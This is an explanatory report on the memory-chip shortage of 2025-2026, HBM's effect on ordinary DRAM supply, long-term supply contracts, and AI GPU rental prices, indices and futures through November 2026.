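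Earlier busts had left Samsung, SK hynix and Micron making nearly all the world's DRAM, and all three lost money. The figures below come from The Star's *Samsung sees tech devices demand recovering in 2024 after record chip loss* (2024), SK hynix (2024) and Micron's *Increasing demand and disciplined supply improving industry outlook* (2023). Micron's figures are net results for fiscal years ending around the start of September, and the others are operating results.

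| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung's chip division | +23.8 trillion won | −14.9 trillion won |
| SK Hynix | +6.8 trillion won | −7.7 trillion won |
| Micron | +$8.7 billion | −$5.8 billion |

The Korean losses were about $11 billion and $6 billion, though Samsung's division also makes chips other than memory. In the first quarter of 2023, SK Hynix lost 67 won for every 100 won of sales, according to a company statement carried by TechPowerUp.

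The makers cut output and investment. By June 2023 Micron was starting nearly 30 per cent fewer wafers, according to its *Further reducing wafer starts to approach 30% in both DRAM and NAND* (2023). Its capital spending fell from $12 billion to $7 billion in a year. SK Hynix had invested 19 trillion won in 2022 and planned to cut that by more than half, as Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Turns to Loss for the First Time in 10 Years* reports. But Samsung again invested through the slump. Its capital spending on chips in 2023 was 48.4 trillion won, about as much as the year before, and included new capacity for HBM (Samsung, 2024).

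The AI boom made the glut worse at first. The investor Tunguz cites an estimate that server shipments fell by 22 per cent in 2023 because companies put off replacing ordinary servers to pay for GPUs. The replacements would have used some of the surplus memory.

By the time AI companies needed much more memory, the makers had few new fabs to supply it. In an interview for *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026), Harvard Business School professor Willy Shih recalled talking during the slump with a memory executive who was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start building a fab. Shih said that, in hindsight, the right time to start was the day they talked.

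### HBM development during the losses

The memory makers protected research spending much better than factory spending. Micron's revenue fell from $30.8 billion to about $15.5 billion in fiscal 2023, but its operating expenses, which are mostly research and development, rose slightly from $4.2 billion to $4.3 billion. Samsung spent a company-record 7.55 trillion won on research in the last quarter of 2023, according to The Korea Times (2024), though that figure covers phones and televisions as well as chips.

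SK Hynix's sales of HBM3, then the newest generation of HBM, grew more than fivefold in 2023 while its total revenue fell by 27 per cent. TrendForce's *Strong Performance in HBM Ends SK Hynix’s Four Consecutive Quarters of Losses* (2024) credits HBM with returning the company to profit at the end of 2023.

New generations of HBM also kept arriving about every two years. SK Hynix started volume production of HBM2E in July 2020, HBM3 in June 2022 and HBM3E in March 2024. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's next AI system in March 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). According to Daum's *Samsung's semiconductor slump sees it post worst profit in 15 years*, Samsung said in January 2024 that it would mass-produce HBM4 in 2026.

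HBM was an easy project to protect because demand for it was growing while demand for almost everything else the companies made was shrinking. We can infer less from this period about what would happen to HBM if AI spending itself collapsed. Success also depended on more than money. Samsung had the largest budget, but it struggled throughout 2024 to get Nvidia's approval for its newest HBM, and SK Hynix became Nvidia's main supplier.

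### How HBM reduces the supply of other memory

An HBM chip needs extra space for the connections that run through the stack, and one bad chip can ruin a whole stack. A wafer therefore yields far fewer usable bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gives a trade ratio of three to one, so each bit of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three bits of DDR5, the current standard DRAM. The ratio rises with each generation of HBM.

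Suppose the industry can process 100 wafers, and each yields one unit of ordinary DRAM or a third of a unit of HBM. It starts by using 15 wafers for HBM and 85 for ordinary DRAM. The table shows what happens when HBM output doubles.

| | HBM | Ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 85 |
| HBM output doubles | 10 | 70 |
| HBM output doubles and capacity grows by 20 per cent | 10 | 90 |
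| The same, with a trade ratio of four to one | 10 | 80 |

In the third row, a 20 per cent increase in factory capacity gives buyers of ordinary memory only 6 per cent more. In the last row, they get less than before, even though the industry has built more fabs and runs them all at full capacity.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

Spot prices started rising steeply in May 2025, according to Hutcheson. Chipmakers were unprepared because American tariffs announced that April had led them to expect a weak second half of the year, and they were planning to stop making DDR4. The resulting shortage pushed the price of DDR4 above that of the newer DDR5.

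The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The DDR4 chip that had cost $1.81 during the glut reached $27.50 in October 2026.

TechRadar also reports estimates by Counterpoint, a research firm, that DRAM revenue was just under $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 369 per cent more than a year earlier and about 20 times the revenue at the bottom of the glut. Shipments, measured in bits, grew by about 4 per cent. If that is growth over the year, the average price rose about 4.5-fold. But Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* forecasts that industry shipments will grow by a low to mid-20s percentage in 2026, so the 4 per cent may be growth since the previous quarter. If shipments grew by 23 per cent over the year, the average price rose about 3.8-fold. Either way, higher prices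 explain most of the extra revenue.

The increases have since slowed. The table shows TrendForce's estimates and forecasts of contract prices for ordinary DRAM, as reported by Roytburg, Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) and EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

| Quarter | Rise from the previous quarter |
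|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | 58–63% |
| July–September 2026 | 13–18% |
| October–December 2026 | 10–15% |
| January–March 2027 | 5–10% |
| April–June 2027 | 3–8% |
| July–September 2027 | 0–5% |
| October–December 2027 | 0–5% |

On these forecasts, memory would still cost 8 to 31 per cent more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Forecasts this far ahead deserve little confidence, because they can change quickly. On 6 November TrendForce expected price increases to gain momentum in early 2027, but 12 days later it forecast smaller increases.

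HBM started the shortage, but ordinary memory prices have recently risen faster than HBM prices. AI agents run much of their work on general-purpose servers, which use DDR5. Nvidia also planned to use LPDDR5, the low-power memory found in phones, in some of its AI chips. Counterpoint found that HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell in the third quarter of 2026, although HBM revenue nearly doubled.

The rise in ordinary DRAM prices has reversed the makers' incentives. A gigabit of HBM takes up as much wafer area as three gigabits of ordinary DRAM. When ordinary DRAM sold for 20 to 30 cents a gigabit, that area could have earned 60 to 90 cents as ordinary memory. By October 2026 ordinary DRAM cost about $2 a gigabit, so the same area could earn about $6, while the price of a gigabit of HBM4 was heading towards $4. HBM buyers now have to pay more to keep their share of the wafers. According to the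 Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Micron said in September that its HBM prices for 2027 were sharply higher, which narrowed the gap in profit margin between HBM and ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 a gigabit in 2027.

### Memory's share of AI spending

TrendForce expects the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027, and memory's share of it to rise from 47 per cent in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027. If they spent 100 units in 2025, the forecasts work out as follows.

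| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 198 | 297 |
| Memory | 93 | 202 |
| Everything else | 105 | 95 |

Spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power, would fall by about 9 per cent in a year when total spending rose by half. Nvidia expects to grow by about 70 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with such a fall even though part of what it charges pays for HBM, so the 68 per cent forecast may well be too high.

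Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* that Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya put memory at about 35 per cent of AI infrastructure spending in June. Prices have risen since, and Arya was measuring a different total. He describes memory as a tax on data-centre spending that could slow its growth. More expensive memory also raises the price of servers, which puts upward pressure on the cost of renting AI chips.

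### Less memory per dollar

In September 2026, *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) found that the price of a 64-gigabyte set of fast DDR5 for a home computer had risen from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in a year. A dollar therefore bought about 82 per cent less of this memory than it had a year earlier.

Phone buyers are paying more as well. The research firm IDC, quoted by Burke and colleagues, forecasts that phone shipments will fall by 16.7 per cent in 2026 and that the average price will rise by 27.6 per cent to $581. Total spending on phones would still rise by about 6 per cent. Cheap phones are affected most because memory is a larger part of their cost. Roytburg reports that entry-level 5G phones in India cost about 30 per cent more in May than in the previous October.

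PC brands have also reduced the storage in mainstream models, so buyers get less for their money. Evertiq reports that the supply of DRAM for PCs could shrink in 2027 as memory makers move more capacity to servers.

Most of the extra money goes to the memory makers. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports that Micron earned revenue of $54.2 billion in the quarter to early September 2026 at a gross margin of 87 per cent, so the memory it sold cost about $7 billion to make. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter was 107.4 trillion won, seven times what its chip division lost in all of 2023, even though its phone and network division made a loss.

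Performance per dollar has fallen sharply in memory, even though the technology has kept improving. Micron's newest manufacturing process fits more bits on each wafer, and HBM4 moves data faster than HBM3E. Measuring technical progress by price alone would wrongly show memory going back many years.

### New factories and Chinese makers

Micron's capital spending rose from $7 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $27 billion in fiscal 2026. The company plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second half. Much of the money is for the following sites.

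| Site | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Singapore, packaging for HBM | Contributing in the first half of 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan, an existing fab that Micron bought | Sizeable shipments in mid-2027 |
| First Idaho fab | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Second Idaho fab | First wafers in late 2028 |
| First New York fab | Supply from 2030 |

Fabs produce their first wafers well before they reach full production. According to Roytburg, new fabs from Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and the flash maker Kioxia should reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Several companies will therefore add capacity at about the same time, as they did before the gluts of 1985 and 1996. Micron, which has a commercial interest in telling customers that supply will stay tight, expects memory to be scarcer in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years than in 2026. It said in September that it could not see when supply would catch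 up with demand.

Chinese companies are expanding too. The largest DRAM maker among them is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016 with government backing. EconoTimes reports that most of the capacity planned in China should be available within two years and may push contract prices down. American export controls make it harder for Chinese makers to buy the most advanced equipment, so these companies are a greater threat in ordinary DRAM than in HBM.

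High prices give Chinese memory makers a chance to grow even if their costs are higher, as the shortage of 1988 did for South Korean makers. Government support may also keep some Chinese fabs open through the next slump, as it kept weak shipyards open.

### Agreements with a floor and a ceiling

Large buyers have responded to the shortage by signing contracts of three to five years, which now cover up to 70 per cent of the memory makers' capacity, according to Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*.

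Micron has described its agreements in the most detail. They are take-or-pay contracts, so the customer has to pay for an agreed volume whether or not it wants the chips. Most run from 2026 to 2030. The largest generally cap the price at the market level of the second quarter of 2026 and set a minimum price that would give Micron a higher gross margin than at the peak of any past cycle. Lichtenberg puts the highest of those past margins in the low 60s per cent.

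These figures give a rough estimate of the floor. Micron's gross margin was about 85 per cent in the quarter to May 2026, so memory that sold for $100 cost about $15 to make. At a 62 per cent margin, it would sell for about $40. If costs stay the same, the floor must be at least 40 per cent of the ceiling, and prices under the contracts could still fall by up to 60 per cent.

Suppose the ceiling is $100 and the floor is $40. If the market price rises to $130, the customer pays $100, and if it falls to $20, the customer pays $40. At any price in between, the customer pays the market price.

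By September Micron had signed 26 agreements worth at least $150 billion at their minimum prices and volumes, according to Wallstreetcn. Customers had promised $32 billion in deposits and other guarantees, about 21 per cent of the $150 billion, and had committed to buy more than 75 per cent of Micron's 2027 output.

A deposit of this size would not hold a customer to its contract in a severe slump. Suppose a customer has agreed to buy $1 billion of memory at the floor price and has deposited $210 million. If the market price falls to half the floor, the customer could abandon the contract, buy the same memory elsewhere for $500 million and still save $290 million after losing the deposit. Micron could sue for the rest, but it might prefer to renegotiate with a customer it hoped to keep. Micron also plans to return the deposits towards the second half of the term, so they will protect it least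 around 2029 and 2030, after much of the new capacity has opened.

Buyers without such contracts are competing for what is left. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that industry sources expected the leading makers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent over the next two to three quarters. Total output is growing, so the forecast presumably refers to the memory available to smaller buyers.

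### Whether the cycle has ended

Many analysts think the agreements have changed the industry. Brian Chin of the investment bank Stifel said they were evidence of a paradigm shift that could make future downturns milder. Arya argued that Micron's shares should trade at a higher multiple of its profits because those profits are now more predictable. Burke and colleagues also think the makers have found a way to suppress the cycle, but at consumers' expense.

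Shih expects the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude". Hutcheson wrote in November 2025 that he would be surprised if long-term agreements returned, and that they would not be permanent if they did, because customers always want lower prices. The agreements have since returned, but they have not yet gone through a fall in prices, so it is unclear whether they will last.

Under these agreements, customers must leave a deposit and pay for everything they order, so they have much less reason to double order. Micron's contracted demand is therefore better evidence of what customers expect to need than cancellable orders would be. But customers may still be wrong about how much memory they will need in 2030.

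If they are wrong, the contracts will change who loses money without removing the surplus. Suppose the industry can make 100 units, customers with contracts have agreed to take 50, and everyone else buys the other 50. Demand then falls by a fifth in both groups, to 40 units each. The contract customers still have to take 50, so they have 10 to resell. With the makers' other 50, the open market has 60 units for customers who want 40. Without contracts, the same surplus of 20 units would be spread over a market with demand for 80. Spot prices could therefore fall further than in past busts, even if the makers' average price fell less.

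Having only three large makers did not prevent the 2023 glut, when the same three companies dominated DRAM and had some of the worst losses in their history. All three are now adding capacity, and Chinese competitors are expanding too. Fewer companies may still find it easier to hold back investment, and Micron promises to stay disciplined. The agreements are meant to protect Micron from the next glut, but it has told investors that they also make it more confident about capital spending, so they may be adding to the capacity that causes one.

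## The price of renting an AI chip, 2023 to 2026

Rents for AI chips have fallen and recovered once. A one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 cost about $3 an hour during the 2023 shortage, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Rents kept rising until autumn 2026 and began to fall again in November. Several companies track these rents, and their figures often differ.

### From $3 to $1.70 and back

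SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes two price histories for the H100. One comes from a survey of one-year contract prices and gives the range of the middle half of answers. The other, the composite index, averages current prices from many cloud companies. The table shows the midpoint of each contract range beside the composite. Because the two columns measure different things, a price in one isn't comparable with a later price in the other.

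| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | $6.62 |
| April–June 2024 | $2.35 | $4.77 |
| October–December 2024 | $2.00 | $3.91 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.95 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.78 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | – |

The one-year rent fell 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025, or about 21 per cent a year. Companies kept buying more AI chips throughout, so falling rents did not cause a bust.

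Part of the fall came from competition. SemiAnalysis reports that cloud companies had plenty of spare chips before late 2025 and cut prices to keep them in use. The rest came from the arrival of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which do the same work at lower cost. But by early 2026 some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, even though most people in the industry had expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down much further. An older chip evidently loses little of its rental value when customers can't get a newer one.

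### What each index measures

For its one-year series, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, customers and resellers every month and checks their answers against actual deals. The composite takes one price an hour from each provider and gives the hyperscalers extra weight. It rejects implausible jumps, and when a provider's price is missing it uses the last one for a limited time. These rules prevent errors but may also make the composite slow to reflect real price changes. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the composite hardly moved while the one-year rent rose by 38 per cent, probably because hyperscalers seldom change their posted prices.

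Silicon Data, a start-up that sells data on the market, publishes daily indices of GPU rental prices. It introduced the first, for the H100, in May 2025 (Silicon Data, 2025). According to *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI*, the company processes 3.5 million data points a day from more than 30 sources to calculate an average spot price. Ornn, which runs a rental marketplace, bases its index on completed deals instead.

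Suppose ten companies rent out the same chip. Eight post a price of $3 but have no chips free, and the other two are renting theirs out at $6. The ten prices average $3.60, but completed deals average $6, which is what a new customer would have to pay. The lower figure is closer to what existing customers pay. In a shortage, an index of completed deals should therefore rise sooner and further than an average of posted prices, and fall sooner when the shortage eases.

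The indices diverged in spring 2026. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous guide to Silicon Data's indices, reports that the price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose by 24 per cent in March while the H100's barely moved. Tunguz (2026) reports that Ornn's B200 price rose by 114 per cent between early March and late April, from $2.31 to $4.95. SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back at short notice. When prices vary this widely, an index can change a great deal just because different companies have chips available.

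It is also unclear which prices move first. Tunguz thinks spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days, while SemiAnalysis thinks posted prices often follow contracts. Early 2026 fits SemiAnalysis' view better, since one-year H100 contract prices were rising by February, while Ornn's B200 price was still only $2.31 in early March. But this is weak evidence because the prices are for different chips.

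### Why rents rose in 2026

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps. Several agents often work on a task at once, and each uses far more computing than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about three months later, and much of the demand came from its programming agent, Claude Code. Image and video generators also increased demand for chips. SemiAnalysis argues that these tools are worth five to ten times what they cost, so customers would keep using them at much higher prices.

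Supply also grew more slowly than planned. As memory became more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies responded by delaying or cancelling new installations.

AI laboratories reduced the supply further by renewing their leases on older H100s and H200s (the H200 is an H100 with more memory). Those chips would otherwise have become available to smaller customers. Companies renting on demand also held on to their chips, and some sublet part of what they had.

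Rents also rose because cloud companies that expected further increases rushed to buy hardware, which made it scarcer. This resembles double ordering, although a company that takes delivery of its chips eventually adds to the supply of chips for rent.

SemiAnalysis does not estimate how much each cause contributed. Tunguz emphasises new AI models, noting that every major release since September 2025 came shortly before or during a jump in B200 prices. But laboratories release models so often that almost any jump would have come close to a release.

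The shortage got worse over the summer. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) said that "GPU supply has gone to zero". On Ornn's figures, an H200 cost about $3.15 an hour in late April and about $7.80 at its peak in early November, two and a half times as much. Silicon Data's figures, reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show a smaller rise for the B200. Its spot price was 28 per cent higher in November than in May, while prices had risen by 22 per cent for 12-month contracts and 14 per cent for 24-month contracts.

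### The price of a short commitment

Prices for longer contracts had risen less because customers expected the shortage to ease. A customer who will pay $10 an hour this month won't agree to pay that for five years if they expect to rent chips for $5 an hour next year.

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares data centres' revenue per megawatt of capacity under contracts of different lengths. A megawatt supports roughly 480 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which together provide about 4.2 million chip-hours a year. The last column of the table uses these figures to give a rough conversion of the revenue into hourly rent per chip.

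| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rent per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months, CoreWeave | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period, SpaceX (HSBC estimate) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years, IREN | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| Five years, IREN to Nvidia | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.30–4.45 |
| Five years, Nscale average | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
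| Five years, IREN to Microsoft | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

A three-year contract at $4.75 an hour would cost the same as renting short-term if rents stayed at $9.50 for the first six months and then averaged $3.80, about 60 per cent less, for the remaining two and a half years. The fall that companies expected was probably smaller, because owners accept lower rents in return for certainty and some of these contracts date from before the summer. Still, a substantial decline would not have surprised the companies signing them.

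### What happened in November

The clearest sign of a change came from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also develops the Grok AI models and rents out computing. In a report to clients on 24 November, SemiAnalysis wrote that SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), an article in Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報), notes that the new price is close to what large customers such as Anthropic and Google pay. Small customers no longer had to pay a premium for scarce chips.

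SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX was offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below Ornn's H200 price of $6.53. Neither company had confirmed this by 27 November, and Anthropic's reasons are unknown. It may need less computing than it expected, or it may be replacing old chips with new ones.

SpaceX's leases gave it a reason to act quickly. In May Anthropic had agreed to use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the initial terms of some of its contracts with SpaceX end in January and March 2027, after which either side can leave on 90 days' notice. At $6.53 an hour each, 50,000 chips earn about $238 million a month. Accepting $5 instead would reduce SpaceX's revenue by about $670 million over a year, equal to 2.8 months' rent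 at $6.53. If SpaceX expected to take longer than that to find a tenant at the higher price, cutting the price was the better choice.

Other sellers were also looking for customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before it was published. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers report that AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out capacity. During the shortage, some had apparently reserved more than they could use, much as customers double order. Unlike a customer who cancels an order, a start-up with a lease still has to pay.

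Estimates of the fall in rents range from less than 10 per cent to 40 per cent:

| Measure | Chips | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ornn, early November to 24 November | B200 | −8.8% |
| SemiAnalysis contract prices, October to November | B300 and GB300 | −10% |
| Ornn, early November to 24 November | H200 | −16% |
| Featherless AI's new three- to five-year contracts, compared with the October average | B200 and B300 | −20% |
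| Ornn, mid-October to 24 November | B300 | −24% |
| SpaceX's asking prices for small clusters | Blackwell | −20% to −35% |
| Some multi-year contracts, over a few weeks | Nvidia's most advanced chips | −30% to −40% |

The 10 per cent figure comes from *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗* (2026), on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). The fall was the first monthly one on record for most of these contracts, but the B300 and GB300 are recent versions of Blackwell, so their price records are short. The largest figure is from The Information, as quoted in 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which also gives the Featherless figure.

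The largest and smallest estimates could both be right. The Information's figure covers only some contracts, while SemiAnalysis's is a market average. If a third of contracts became 30 per cent cheaper and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by 10 per cent.

Timing could also explain the difference. Suppose rent is $10 for the first 20 days of November and $7 for the last ten. The November average is $9, or 10 per cent below October's, although rent has fallen by 30 per cent. December's average would then be another 22 per cent lower, even if rent stayed at $7. A much smaller fall in December would suggest that the steep cuts affected only part of the market.

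Some prices were rising by the end of the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on 28 November and the B300 at $10.85. H100 and H200 prices also rose that week. The B300 was the newest chip, and its premium over the B200 had shrunk from about 27 to 14 per cent, which accounted for some of the decline.

### The case for a glut

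The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, wrote that if the reports are true, the decline has only just begun. Supply will certainly grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that companies shipped 10.1 million AI chips in 2025 and will ship 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. Shipments in 2027 would therefore equal 88 per cent of those in 2025 and 2026 combined. Newer chips are also faster, so computing capacity should grow faster than the number of chips.

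A new American rule has also reduced the number of customers by stopping Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia. According to 华尔街见闻, owners of about 300 megawatts of capacity that foreign customers had been renting are now looking for new tenants. That is enough power for about 144,000 GB300s. Chinese companies presumably still want the computing, so this part of the fall in rents doesn't indicate that AI has become less useful. The loss of these customers is also a one-off change, unlike the growth in chip production.

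财联社 adds that more expensive borrowing and delays in building data centres have reduced demand for Nvidia's chips. A shortage of data centres can leave servers unsold even when customers cannot get the computing they want.

But rents would have to fall much further before overcapacity left the industry unable to cover its costs. Cape Fear Advisors spreads the cost of building a data centre and filling it with chips over five years, which gives $8.6–11.4 million per megawatt per year, or about $2.05–2.70 per chip-hour, before electricity and interest. SpaceX's reduced price of $10–12 is roughly four to six times as much. Owners with five-year contracts at $2.30 have a much smaller margin, but the November decline doesn't affect them until those contracts end.

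### A small market with new supply

SemiAnalysis thinks November's prices reflect a market that is starting to work again. For most of 2026, laboratories and hyperscalers reserved almost all new chips for five years, so very few were available for less than three years. The few customers who needed chips immediately had to pay extremely high prices.

Suppose customers with long contracts have reserved 95 of 100 chips and everyone else competes for the other five. Adding two unreserved chips raises total capacity by 2 per cent but the supply available to everyone else by 40 per cent. Rents in this small market can therefore fall steeply while the industry as a whole is still short of chips.

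New supply is arriving in this part of the market. An Nvidia programme with partners including Firmus and SharonAI is bringing more than 600 megawatts into service, mostly for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts and plans to rent out some of it on short terms without finding all its customers first. Buyers can now reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price. Start-ups that could not get chips at any price a few months ago benefit most.

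This explanation fits the evidence best, since rents are still well above their spring levels and longer contracts had already priced in a fall. A glut could still follow, and it would also begin with new supply and lower prices. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals, so it has some incentive to describe the market as healthy. The number of new contracts would help test the explanation. If demand is strong, lower rents should quickly attract customers for the new capacity. If cloud companies cut rents again and still have chips left over, demand is weaker than they thought.

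### Large and small clusters

Musk responded to SemiAnalysis' figures by arguing that there are now two markets. He confirmed SpaceX's cuts but said rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections, and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips whose users don't need such fast connections.

When a laboratory trains a large model, thousands of chips work on the same calculation and constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave them idle. A laboratory that needs 20,000 linked chips therefore can't replace them with 20 separate clusters of 1,000. A company that is only running a finished model can use small clusters, because it can divide its users among them.

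Two offers don't fit this division. SpaceX is offering the 50,000 H200s below the market price, though that is far more than 5,000 chips, and buyers are negotiating over orders for 20,000 GB300s. The H200 is an older chip and both offers are for 2027, so the age of the chips and the delivery date may matter as much as the size of the cluster.

Musk's own attempt to rent chips supports the idea that they are scarce today. He said SpaceX urgently wanted to rent GB300s to run Grok, so that it could use the unrented part of its Colossus 2 data centre entirely for training. He wanted only chips that were already installed and switched on. SpaceX is therefore looking for more chips even as it cuts the prices it charges for its own. But it also profits from renting out large clusters, and Musk published no prices to support his claim.

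### Falling prices for AI models

Rents ultimately depend on what people will pay for the output of AI models, and that output has been getting cheaper. Parekh reports that B200 rents rose by 48 per cent between late August and late November while Anthropic's token prices fell by 49 per cent.

Suppose a company rents chips by the hour and spends 30 cents on them for each dollar of tokens it sells. If rent rises by 48 per cent and the token price falls by 49 per cent, it spends 87 cents on chips for each dollar of sales. To get back to 30 cents, it would have to produce 2.9 times as many tokens per chip-hour. Better software and smaller models can greatly increase output, but a 2.9-fold increase in three months would be hard to achieve. Large laboratories are less exposed because most of their chips are on long contracts at older, lower rents.

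*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, Axios, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. People are using AI more as it gets cheaper, but growth in spending has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the most, because cheap models can now do much of their work.

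If token prices fall by 49 per cent, usage has to rise by 96 per cent for spending to stay the same. Demand for chips also depends on how many tokens each chip produces. If usage doubles while output per chip triples, the industry needs a third fewer chips. Usage therefore has to grow faster than output per chip to absorb next year's shipments. A slowdown in AI spending is a better warning of a glut than falling token prices, because that spending eventually has to pay for the chips.

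### Testing for a bubble

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* examines whether AI is in a financial bubble. A bubble is different from a glut, because investors can overpay for shares in a company whose chips are all busy. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) argues that no single test can settle the matter and proposes combining several:

- Discounted cash-flow models estimate what an investment is worth from its expected future income, but the answer depends heavily on the assumptions.
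- Econometric tests can detect explosive price growth, but can't show that buyers are irrational.
- Log-periodic power law models look for prices that rise ever faster with increasingly frequent dips. They need careful calibration to avoid false alarms.
- Measures of investor sentiment can identify hype, but not what an asset is worth.
- Payback calculations compare the cost of new capacity with its revenue. They depend on how long chips last, how busy they are and what customers will pay.

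The 114 per cent rise in Ornn's B200 rental price in spring would look explosive, but a real shortage can also cause such a rise. Speculation is harder than with shares or houses because nobody can store an hour of computing to sell next month. A company can still reserve chips it doesn't need and hope to sublet them at a higher price.

The payback time depends mostly on the contract. In October Jensen Huang said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion and brings in $40 billion a year. On those figures, revenue equals the initial cost after 15 months. With a five-year contract at $9.7 million per megawatt, that takes more than five years, even before electricity costs. The same data centre could therefore pass or fail an investor's payback test, depending on how long current short-term rents last.

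*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* also cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital spending rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16 per cent a year. Spending by the four largest buyers has recently grown about five times as fast. Even in this fairly optimistic forecast, chip and equipment sellers would have to adjust to much slower growth.

### Betting on future rents

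Futures, contracts that fix a price today for a later date, could pass some of the risk of falling rents to investors. In August CME, the large American futures exchange, and Silicon Data announced futures on H100 and B200 rents. Each contract covers the rent of one chip for a month (金融界, *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌*, 2026), or 730 hours (Li, Liu and colleagues, *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026). The buyer and seller settle the difference between the agreed price and Silicon Data's index in cash, and neither delivers any computing.

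Suppose a cloud company will have 1,000 B200s to rent out next March and worries that rents will fall. It sells 1,000 contracts at $9, covering 730,000 chip-hours. The table shows what the company receives if the rent it charges matches the index.

| Index in March | Rent from customers | Gain or loss on futures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4.38 million | +$2.19 million | $6.57 million |
| $9 | $6.57 million | 0 | $6.57 million |
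| $12 | $8.76 million | −$2.19 million | $6.57 million |

The company receives $9 an hour whatever happens. An AI start-up with the opposite worry could buy the contracts and fix its costs.

The protection is weaker if the company's rent doesn't follow the index. If the index falls to $7 but small clusters rent for only $5, the company receives $3.65 million from customers and $1.46 million from the futures, or $7 an hour in all. At the prices EconoTimes reported, the owner of 1,000 B300s who hedged with B200 futures in the last week of November would have lost about $480,000 of monthly rent as the B300 got cheaper and another $310,000 on the futures as the B200 got more expensive.

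Futures can also leave a company short of cash. If rents rise, the company in the example has to pay its losses on the futures as they occur, perhaps before its customers pay the higher rent. A company with a lot of debt may not have $2.19 million to spare, even though it will get the money back later.

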